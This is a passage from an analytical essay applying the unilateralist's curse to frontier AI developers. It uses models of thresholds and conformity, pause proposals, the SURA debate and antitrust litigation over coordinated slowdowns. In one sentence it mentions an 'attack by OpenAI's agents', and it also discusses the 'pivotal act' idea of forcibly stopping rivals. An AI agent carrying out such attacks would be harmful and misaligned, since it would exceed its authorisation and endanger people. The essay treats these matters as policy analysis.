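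A careful party could still share the results of its safety tests, accounts of what went wrong and the reasoning behind its estimate. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit outside evaluators. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could tell one of them that its estimate of the danger was the lowest, without passing on trade secrets. But they would need to be independent in outlook too. Armstrong complains that scientists who did risky research on flu viruses defended it with reviews by colleagues whose priorities were close to their own. Reviewers like that will tend to miss errors they share with the people they review.

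### Lowering one's own estimate

A party can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, as a sensible bidder does at an auction. An oil company that knows about the winner's curse estimates what a field is worth assuming its bid wins, and bids no more than that. Economists call this bid shading.

For a party considering an initiative, being the only one to act is the counterpart of winning. If somebody else acts, the initiative goes ahead anyway, so the party's choice matters only if all the others hold back. The party should therefore assess what the initiative is worth in that case. If the others hold back because they judged the initiative harmful, that is evidence against it.

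Bostrom and colleagues work out how much difference this makes. They assume that the true values of initiatives follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so before anyone looks at the evidence, an initiative is as likely to be good as bad. Each party's error follows the same curve, independently of the others' errors. Every party knows all this, knows how many parties there are, and acts only if its estimate is above a common threshold *T*. The best threshold is the one at which a party is indifferent between acting and holding back:

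E[*V*\* | own estimate = *T*, all other estimates below *T*] = 0

The left side is the expected value of the initiative, given what the party sees and what the others' restraint implies. *T* is zero for a party with no rivals, 0.54 when there are two parties, and 1 when there are four, which is as large as a typical error.

Suppose one of two parties estimates the initiative's value at 0.4. Its evidence is only as reliable as the starting assumption that the initiative is worth about zero, so its best guess from that evidence alone is halfway between the two, at 0.2. That would be enough to act if it were the only party. But if the second party holds back, the second party's estimate must be below 0.54. This lowers the first party's best guess to about −0.06, so it should hold back too.

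The table applies the thresholds to the initiatives used earlier, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The figure of 1.13 for five parties follows from the same equation.

| Parties | Threshold | Chance that someone acts if *V*\* = −1: without the threshold | With it | Chance that someone acts if *V*\* = +1: without the threshold | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
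| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 97% | 90% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 9% | 99.9% | 94% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 58% | 8% | 99.99% | 95% |

Five careful parties therefore do better than one, both at avoiding harmful initiatives and at undertaking good ones. The threshold rises more slowly as the group grows, so a developer that overlooks one of four rivals is only slightly too bold, while overlooking its only rival is a serious mistake.

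Armstrong's *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012) proves that when a group like this follows the best rule for it, no party can improve the result by switching alone to a different rule. The proof assumes that the parties want the same things, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and can't communicate. Armstrong adds that giving them different roles might work better still.

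However, the right threshold depends on how the other parties behave. A rival that acts on any estimate above zero reveals more by holding back than a cautious rival does, because its estimate must have been negative. With one such rival, a careful party should require an estimate of about 0.84 instead of 0.54. With four, it should require about 3.3, because four independent negative judgements are very strong evidence that the initiative is harmful. But its caution would then achieve little. The chance that someone undertook the harmful initiative would be 58% if the careful party behaved as its four rivals did, and still 50% if it never acted.

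### What a developer would need to know

To discount its estimate properly, a frontier developer would need to know how many others could have taken the same step, including those who decided against it and left the field. It would also need to know how reliable their judgement was and how many of their errors it shared. If everyone relied on the same misleading safety test, four rivals' restraint would be little more evidence against the step than one rival's restraint.

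The hardest thing to learn is why the others held back. A company may have held off training a larger model because it judged the model too dangerous, or because it lacked chips or money. Only the first reason is evidence of danger. A rival's decision to go ahead can be equally hard to interpret. If the rival is building only because it expects everyone else to, its decision doesn't show that it thinks building is good for humanity.

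Several companies are already building advanced AI, so a developer may argue that it needn't ask what would follow if all the others abstained. In the model, this means that its own choice makes no difference. It then can't justify building by pointing to the diseases AI will cure, because its rivals' AI would cure them too. It would need to argue that its own participation makes the result safer or better. Rivals also haven't all taken the same steps. Each time the leading company plans to train a more capable system than anyone else has, it can still ask what would follow if all the others abstained from that step.

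The five imaginary developers show how large the discount might be. The limit on the added risk was 2.6%, so the developer that estimates 1% has a margin of 1.6 percentage points. The five estimates have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If that is the size of a typical error, the threshold of 1.13 requires a margin of about 10 points. No developer could have that margin, since even an estimate of zero would leave only 2.6 points. A bell curve describes risks this small poorly, so we shouldn't take the 10 points literally. But when estimates vary this much and the possible safety gain is so small, no private estimate is reliable enough to act on.

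Suppose the developer at 1% learns the other four estimates, which average about 12%, and takes a weighted average of all five. For the result to stay below 2.6%, the developer would have to give its own estimate about six times as much weight as the other four combined. It might have a good reason to do so, such as an experiment the others haven't seen, but then it should show them the experiment before it builds. If they lower their estimates, the developer is no longer alone in its judgement. If they don't, it has learned that the experiment is less convincing than it thought.

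Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This promise does not discount the company's own judgement, because it depends on what the company believes. A party that follows the principle of conformity would sometimes hold back even when it still believed it should go ahead.

### Whether rational parties escape the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse but objects that it applies only to irrational parties. Someone who acts on their own belief without considering when their choice would change the outcome is making a mistake, even if they know nothing about the others' opinions. If all the parties were rational and cared about the common good, the essay argues, adding more of them would not necessarily make a harmful action certain.

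Careful reasoning can go round in a circle. Suppose that each of five parties receives only a favourable or unfavourable impression of an initiative, which is correct 84% of the time. One party has a favourable impression. It reasons that its choice matters only if the other four hold back, and that they would do so only if they all had unfavourable impressions. It would then be the lone optimist described earlier, with odds of about 150 to 1 that the initiative is harmful, so it holds back. But if the others reason in the same way, they will hold back whatever their impressions are, and their restraint is no evidence that the initiative is harmful. The first party might as well trust its own impression and act. But if everyone realises this and does the same, holding back is again a sign of an unfavourable impression.

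The solution is for each party to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. Bostrom and colleagues noted in the 2013 version of their paper that the best strategy can involve this kind of randomness, and that each party should act less often as the group grows. In this example, each should act on a favourable impression about 46% of the time, which lowers the chance that somebody undertakes a harmful initiative from 58% to 32%. That chance stays close to 32% however many parties join, whereas with naive parties it approaches certainty.

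So the essay is right that rational parties need not be doomed to make the mistake. But a 32% chance of undertaking a harmful initiative is still very bad, and a majority vote among the same five would reduce it to 3%. The essay itself recommends voting for this reason. (The thresholds in the table do better than 32% because a party with a detailed estimate can hold back when its evidence is weak and act when it is strong. A party with only a yes-or-no impression can't tell the difference.)

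The theory behind the essay comes from the study of juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who must be unanimous to convict and who consider when their votes matter. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that her vote can change the verdict only if everyone else has found the evidence convincing, and so vote to convict. As a result, a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person. A group can therefore decide badly even when its members rationally allow for each other's judgement.

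People also find this reasoning very hard. In an experiment in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012), each participant voted with two computers on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar and won $2 if the majority was right. The computers could see the ball. If it was red, both voted red, and if it was blue, each voted blue with a known probability. A participant's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so the right answer was always to vote blue. After many rounds, 79% of participants still failed to vote this way, and detailed feedback reduced that share only to 50%.

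A second group saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22% failed. When those who had succeeded then played the original version, 79% failed to draw the right conclusion from votes they had to imagine.

There is some evidence that people do better than this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found that in groups of three or six under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for conviction against their own private information, roughly as the theory predicts. Esponda and Vespa reply that these participants may have had another motive, such as not wanting to be the one who decided the verdict. AI companies can hire people who understand the mathematics, but they will still have to guess how many rivals there are, how accurate those rivals are and whether they reason the same way. The experiments suggest that a developer should try to see its rivals' actual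 estimates instead of relying on its ability to infer them from the rivals' restraint.

### Keeping one's belief but letting others decide

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually make the calculation, so they offer a simpler approach, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer could keep believing that the risk is 1% and let someone else make the decision.

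Almost any rule that leaves one decision-maker will remove the curse. In their example, the tallest person able to undertake the initiative decides, and everyone else abstains. With five parties, this lowers the chance that a harmful initiative goes ahead from 58% to 16%, because only one person can make the mistake. Height has nothing to do with good judgement, and nobody would accept the rule, but it shows that much of the danger comes from having several independent chances to act.

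One reason to hold back from an act one believes would benefit humanity comes from rule consequentialism, the view that right acts are those permitted by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A rule of deference could be one of them, even though it would sometimes prevent a good act. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that a person should accept an authority if obeying it makes her more likely to do what she has good reason to do. A developer that wants the best for humanity can accept this argument without admitting that its estimate is wrong.

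Deferring to an existing institution is more practical than deferring to someone chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest person. After two published studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and to seek outside advice on them. Under this agreement, an author's own judgement no longer settled whether a paper was published, although it was not a law.

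A developer doesn't satisfy this rule merely by obeying its country's laws. Legal permission to build a system isn't a judgement that building it would be wise, and if the law only requires the company to publish its safety plans, the company still makes the decision. Even if governments did decide, each would do so only for its own territory. Suppose that three governments control all the frontier developers, and that each is as accurate as a single party in the model. The chance that at least one permits a harmful initiative is then 40%, compared with 58% for five independent companies and 16% for one decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deference to institutions only where universal deference would lift the curse, and national permission to build something that endangers every country doesn't meet that condition.

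Where no suitable institution exists, the parties can hold off until they create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The suspension lasted until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The case is encouraging, although those scientists had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

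A developer that can't arrange a vote can imagine one and act only if it thinks most of those able to act would be in favour. The developer at 1% would predict a vote of four to one against building, so it would hold back. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so some optimists would wrongly predict a win. Bostrom and colleagues think the rule would still help, as long as the optimists realised they were unusually optimistic.

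On some questions, AI companies hardly need to guess how a vote among them would go. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that their leaders have already backed a slowdown, and in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls racing ahead at all costs absurd. A developer that imagined a vote on continuing at full speed should therefore expect it to fail. A vote on stopping altogether might well fail too, since Amodei and others oppose a halt. The rule gives clear guidance only about a specific proposal, such as whether to train a particular system this year.

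### Galileo, Ellsberg and other dissenters

The principle of conformity would have been bad advice for some of history's most admired people. Bostrom and colleagues admitted in 2013 that it seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they called "embarrassing for our argumentation". They questioned whether he was in the situation they describe, since perhaps few others could have done his work and not everyone involved cared only about the common good. But one could say much the same about AI developers, so this reply would exempt too many people from the principle.

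Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's better reply is that several biases can operate at once. If scholars in Galileo's time deferred too much to authority, the unilateralist's curse may have helped by offsetting that bias, and removing the curse alone would then have made things worse. They suspect that science now has little bias against independent action, because it gives prizes for originality. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disagrees, arguing that people still face strong pressure to conform.

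This disagreement matters less for frontier AI, where competition puts developers under strong pressure to go ahead, so there is no obvious excess of caution for the curse to correct. (The essay is more persuasive about opinions than about actions. As a commenter on it points out, a group's combined judgement is valuable only if its members think for themselves, so they should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".)

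Bostrom and colleagues reply that we remember successful dissenters better than unsuccessful ones. For irreversible disasters, this reply is stronger than they make it. Nobody could have recorded a unilateral decision that wiped out humanity, so the historical record would contain no such decision even if people had often come close to making one. A good record of lone action is therefore no evidence that this kind of gamble is safe.

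If Galileo had been wrong, his error would also have been easy to correct, because later astronomers could have refuted him. We can use the model to compare correctable errors with permanent ones. Suppose an initiative is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and five parties can each act alone. The best threshold is about 1.1. If we count the harm ten times as heavily because it is permanent, the best threshold rises to about 1.7. The chance that somebody undertakes a harmful initiative then falls from 8% to under 2%, while the chance that a good one goes ahead falls from 95% to 75%. That loss is smaller than it looks if a party that holds back this year can reconsider next year.

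Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, is a more difficult case. Most of the officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, so if Ellsberg had followed an imaginary vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. This gives the answer most people want, but the principle then depends on who gets to vote, which they leave open.

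Even so, Ellsberg's example doesn't help a developer that wants to build alone. He gave the public information that a small group had withheld, whereas the developer would be part of a small group choosing to put the public in danger. His closest counterpart in AI is an employee who reveals that a company has hidden evidence of danger. It would be a serious mistake to apply the principle to that employee by asking how the company's other staff would vote. The case would be different if the employee wanted to publish the method for building a dangerous system, because nobody could undo the publication.

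### Helping the powerful to cooperate

Conformity can also make a powerful group stronger. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of mafia bosses whose cartel any one of them could destroy by leaving. Everyone else is better off if each boss is ready to leave whenever he likes. If the bosses believed they were serving the common good and followed the principle of conformity, the cartel would last longer. The reply, again, is to count the opinions of people outside the group.

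Some critics see a similar danger in AI companies' plans to slow down together. Amodei says some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and he presents it as an advantage that developers could gain time for safety work without losing commercial ground. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. An equal slowdown would preserve the lead that, as Karpf points out, Amodei's company currently holds in the race he wants to slow.

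This is a good reason to have outsiders supervise any agreement, but a developer should still discount its own estimate. It can do that without speaking to its rivals or learning their plans, so it gains no power over the market. The danger comes from meetings, votes and shared limits, though these work better than private discounting when everyone is honest.

A cartel is normally less bad than extinction because a later government can break it up. But companies that jointly controlled superintelligent AI might become permanently too powerful for any government to challenge, so an agreement to slow down has to leave someone outside the group with the power to end the agreement.

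## Why restraint by one party differs from action by one party

A single developer can expose everyone to risk by building and launching a dangerous AI system. If it decides against doing so, it can't stop others from building one, so its restraint protects people only if every other capable developer also holds back.

If five developers each independently hold back with a probability of 90%, the chance that all five do so is 0.9^5, or 59%. They will also face the choice again with each new generation of models. If that happens once a year, the chance that nobody has built the system falls to 21% after three years and 0.5% after ten. For a 90% chance that all five hold back in even the first year, each would have to do so with a probability of about 98%.

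Restraint by one party can still delay a dangerous system. If the leading developer stops, the system arrives when the next developer catches up. That would take about six months if the United States pauses, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, or perhaps a couple of years if China stops too. Each additional party that holds back can lengthen the delay, even if nobody can make it permanent.

### Agreements that one party can block

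The bias is reversed when a project needs everyone's cooperation. In these spoiler cases, any one party can block the project, so the most pessimistic party decides whether it goes ahead.

Suppose five governments must all sign a treaty worth +1, and each signs if it estimates the treaty's value above zero. With the independent bell-curve errors used earlier, each government signs 84% of the time, but all five sign only 42% of the time. The treaty fails 58% of the time, which is also how often at least one of five parties would launch an initiative worth −1.

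The correction also reverses, so under the principle of conformity a possible spoiler should become more willing to go along with the others. Each of the five governments should sign unless it estimates the treaty's value at below about −1.13. If all five followed this rule, the good treaty would fail only 8% of the time.

Any of 44 named states can keep the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 from taking effect, because all of them must ratify it first. In 2025 nine had still not done so, including the United States, China and Russia. Yet almost every country had stopped testing, so restraint can last even when the agreement meant to secure it is not in force.

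An optimistic developer that keeps building after all its rivals agree to stop is both a spoiler and a unilateralist, because the same act blocks the pause and launches the system. The principle of conformity then gives it two reasons to hold back. But the principle doesn't always lead to caution. A lone pessimist who followed it wouldn't veto a joint project to build AI under international control.

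An agreement can take effect without a party that refuses to join. A slowdown among the leading developers would work for a while even if those far behind refused. Refusal by a developer close to the lead is a bigger problem, and that developer has the most to gain from refusing once everyone else has stopped.

### Stopping oneself and stopping others

A developer that cancels its own training run is restraining itself, but one that breaks into a rival's data centre to cancel the rival's run is acting on others, as is a government that bombs the data centre. Sabotage needs only one willing party, so it is subject to the unilateralist's curse, except that here the party with the highest estimate of the danger from AI decides.

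Imagine that a cyberattack could end all AI development but had a 10% chance of provoking a war that destroyed humanity. The imaginary developer that puts the added risk from AI at 25% calculates that building would raise the total risk to 27%, while the attack would leave it at 14.5%, so it attacks. But if the five developers' average estimate of 10% is right, building would have led to a total risk of only about 12%. In that case, the developer's sincere pessimism has made everyone less safe, as an optimist's sincere mistake also could.

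A single plan can combine restraint with force. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critic infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for safety research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act". The term usually means a decisive step that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Anthropic has announced no such plan. If a developer followed such a plan, the pause would need no more justification than any other decision not to build, but the pivotal act would need much more.

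Holding back is also much easier to undo than acting. A company that pauses a training run can restart it next month, though it may have fallen behind its competitors. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, or call off a war that has begun.

A company that holds back is the first to bear the consequences. It may lose customers and investors, and its staff may not cooperate. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an older forum post, warns that frustrated researchers could break a pause from inside or leave to speed up a rival. It suggests giving them early warning, other projects or even several years of paid leave. These measures are expensive, but the company chooses to take on that expense, whereas much of the potential harm from a developer's decision to build or sabotage falls on people who had no part in it.

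### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate comes from the group's model of AI progress, which simulates how restrictions would change the dates of future milestones. The simulation delays the pretraining run but lets research and development continue. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

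Two or three days is about 5–7% of six weeks, so in the model Anthropic keeps nearly all the progress it would have made. This is plausible if researchers continue testing ideas on smaller systems, because they can apply what they learn to the postponed run.

A shorter delay elsewhere could achieve more. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if this rule lasted throughout rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The rule applies to each new model and slows the process in which AI systems help build their successors. These estimates are also medians from an uncertain model, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor guide to its effect.

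The six-week delay may still reduce the danger more than two or three extra days would suggest. If Anthropic uses the delay to make the new model harder to steal, that benefit doesn't depend on slowing the field. Practice at stopping may also be valuable, because a company that has never stopped a training run may find it hard to stop one in an emergency. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it, as one of three things safe development depends on.

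### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, several writers who take the danger from AI seriously disagreed about whether a developer should stop if its rivals won't. The dispute began with *Against SURA*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander against a strategy he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Under SURA, AI companies that worry about safety must stop even if they expect the race to continue. Their worried employees, including safety researchers, should resign, and a worried country should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

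Alexander favours a pause that includes everyone, but he thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he argues, much of humanity's hope lies with the careful companies, which would keep racing, use their lead to make a very powerful system safe, and release it just before a careless rival caught up. Only people who care about the danger would heed a call to stop, so it could leave the race to those who don't. Mowshowitz opposes Alexander's essay but accepts what he considers its strongest point, that a global pause may fail and that humanity might survive in many ways that don't involve one.

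To illustrate what the disagreement depends on, suppose that the chance of a global pause is 10%, and that humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving if one happened. If the careful companies stop alone, they lower the chance of survival if no global pause follows. The last column of the table shows how likely a global pause would have to become to make up for that loss.

| Survival without a global pause, if careful companies race | Survival without a global pause, if they have stopped | Chance of a global pause needed |
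|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 28% |
| 75% | 74% | 14% |
| 20% | 15% | 16% |

Stopping alone looks like a bad choice in the first row, where the careful companies are very useful and humanity would probably survive without a pause. It looks much better if those companies make little difference, or if disaster is likely without a pause. So two people with the same goals can still disagree about SURA.

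Mowshowitz doubts that there is always a loss to make up for. He thinks reasonable versions of SURA might improve humanity's chances even without a global pause, though he is unsure. One reason is that careful companies also push the technology forward, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for staying in front, since a company that slowed down would keep some of its influence.

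Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik 2026). He appeals to a rule he says he learned from Alexander's own essays: treat people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A plan for the good side to get there before the bad side fails this test, because every side believes it is the good one. Buterin thinks Alexander's thoughtful version of the plan works out much the same in practice as a crude nationalist one.

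Alexander replied that he also prefers bargaining, but that nobody should demand that the better side surrender when bargaining fails. He compared his position to hating war without asking Ukraine to surrender, and to wanting nuclear disarmament without asking one country to give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the harm the better side might do. In one of his alternatives, drug cartels in Mexico prepare to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the militia or arrest it too.

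Pace is right that a careful AI company differs from Ukraine, because Ukraine's army doesn't risk killing everyone, including the people it defends. But the Mexican government in his analogy can stop both sides and has already stopped one, while Alexander's argument is about what to do when nobody can stop both. Another of Pace's comparisons avoids this problem. In it, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upright than a competitor's. An employee of the safety company has to decide whether to leave while the competitor is still building its own device, and the answer depends on whether the safety company's device would make the competitor's less dangerous.

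Better evidence about the size of the careful companies' lead would help settle the dispute. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander, arguing that precautions slow companies down, so they need a lead to take them. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use. If so, Alexander's plan would allow very little extra safety work, but a lone halt by Anthropic would also delay dangerous AI by less than a month. A longer lead would make both options more valuable.

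It would also help to know whether people who stop persuade others to stop. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. Coxon's warning may have contributed, but in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin also points to the attack by OpenAI's agents and a report on attempts to use Claude in bioweapons research. A halt by one company would be a clearer test, particularly if its rivals had not already planned to slow down.

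The hardest question to answer is whether companies can make superintelligence safe while racing. Mowshowitz is very unsure, and the people who most need to know may find out only by trying.

### Stopping on condition that others follow

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes a conditional pause, in which one leading company would announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments on making AI more capable. It would move the affected staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't pause too.

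A temporary pause answers much of Alexander's objection, because the careful company doesn't leave the race for good. A company that was six months ahead and stopped for one month would still be about five months ahead. Suppose that pausing alone would raise the total risk by half a percentage point, while a joint pause would lower it by five points. Pausing would then be worth trying if the chance that the others followed was above about 9%.

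Irving sees a practical advantage in acting alone at first. A company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and adapt the definition later as others join. He also rejects the idea that a company would find it easier to promise to stop if others did. To keep such a promise, it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies don't usually do.

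But a company that stops first has the same problem when deciding whether to resume. A rival might announce a slowdown and keep training in secret, or stop large training runs but continue its research. The company would do better to say in advance how long it will wait and what rivals would have to do to count as following. Otherwise, impatient investors could make almost any response look inadequate.

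The Soviet Union twice stopped testing nuclear weapons without waiting for the United States to do the same. It first stopped in August 1985, but the United States didn't follow, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In October 1991 it announced another halt, and within a year the United States had stopped too. The first attempt failed without leaving the Soviet Union defenceless, and the second helped to start a halt that lasted for decades. A similar halt in AI would be harder, because seismometers can detect an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, but it is difficult to tell from outside what a data centre is computing.

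Lifland similarly recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. On a smaller scale, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* explores whether individual researchers might pledge to pause if certain conditions are met, without waiting for their employers.

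Critics of pausing worry about what happens after a failed attempt. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI and later resume in a worse position. This is a good argument against a long pause with no plan for ending it. It is weaker against a trial pause of a few weeks by a company with a comfortable lead, but stronger if the company is only a few weeks ahead.

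### What waiting costs

Restraint can also lead to deaths, because people who are ill now may die before a cure arrives, and delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that AI might have reduced.

If AI would end all death on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points to save lives on balance, and a twenty-year halt by more than about 15 points. This assumption greatly overstates AI's likely benefit, but even a tenth of that benefit would matter. Delay also prolongs exposure to other catastrophes, though this has a smaller effect. If they carry a 5% risk spread over a century and AI would remove half of it, each decade of delay raises the required reduction by about a quarter of a point.

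Most of these costs arise only if AI is actually delayed, and one company's halt delays it very little if four others carry on.

A pause that never ended would be far worse, and under Bostrom's definition it might itself be an existential catastrophe. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that this is a real danger. AI progress currently depends on huge investment, which depends on momentum. If a pause frightened investors away, the money might not return, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

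If someone thinks a permanent halt would be as bad as extinction, a pause that lowers the risk from AI by five percentage points is worthwhile only if it has less than a 5% chance of becoming permanent. That is a serious constraint, but the argument about investment doesn't show that the chance is that high. If chips keep improving, building advanced AI keeps getting cheaper, so a pause would probably delay it by years or decades rather than prevent it forever, though such a delay could still do great harm.

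In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to refusing to let someone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. She also thinks the harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little.

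Grace's comparison is too dismissive of people who will die during a delay, but the conditions for a lasting pause support her point about permanence. A voluntary pause lasts only if every capable developer keeps to it year after year, and with the numbers used earlier it had only a 0.5% chance of lasting ten years. A permanent halt would probably need a worldwide authority strong enough to enforce it and unwilling to reverse it. People who fear a permanent halt therefore have more reason to worry about how a global ban would end than about one company's decision to wait.

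### Obstacles to stopping together

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees in July 2026, says that both companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to control the pace across the whole frontier. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This matters because a company that privately wants to slow down may keep racing if it doesn't know that its rivals want the same.

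Martin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without an assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance wouldn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the companies would slow down with that assurance, their situation is closer to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, and monitoring could solve much of the problem.

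Financial pressure makes the incentives worse. In September 2026 both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. AI stocks fell after the leaders called for a slowdown. A company that stopped alone would expect investors to punish it, while a general slowdown would at least not drive investors to a rival.

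The companies also have to decide what they are agreeing to. Leicht explains that pacing means adjusting the speed of progress to how well society is coping, but says nobody has settled how to do this in practice. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, offers a more definite scheme. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain work and other developers stop related work. They resume once they meet agreed safety standards. In one version, each company decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. In others, the companies agree in advance to pause, or a single auditor tests all their models.

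Competition law may prevent stronger forms of coordinated restraint. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, Huamani (2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. They allege that when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay six days earlier, the companies illegally agreed to slow down. They also cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination had begun by then. In their view, slower progress would make subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition.

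The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to each company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control safety. Distrusting such agreements is reasonable, but individual accountability does little for safety if each company that slows down falls behind.

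The court must decide whether public expressions of support amount to an agreement. According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, agreement is the key element of this kind of antitrust case, so a pause that each company decides on alone raises little concern, and the legal risk depends on how much commitment a scheme requires. Irving's conditional pause may therefore be safer if a company announces its own conditions than if it negotiates them with rivals. But a public offer to stop if others do could look like an invitation to agree, and lawyers may advise against it.

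This leaves the companies freest to choose the kind of pause that their rivals can most easily exploit. But the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A slowdown required by law would bind reluctant companies as well as willing ones, at least within the United States.

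## Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it of going too fast. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Ten days after he resigned, four subscribers sued Anthropic and other AI companies for agreeing to slow down.

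A gamble can wrong the people it endangers even if nobody is harmed. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire and she never finds out. Most people would say he has wronged her, although he did her no harm. Building AI might likewise wrong people even if the danger is as small as the developer thinks and nobody is harmed. But drivers also put their neighbours at risk, and few people think driving wrongs anybody. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing others to a chance of harm, and they disagree about what makes some cases of it acceptable.

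### The accusation and the replies

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also wrote that senior people in the industry feared AI more in private than they admitted to the press, and that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

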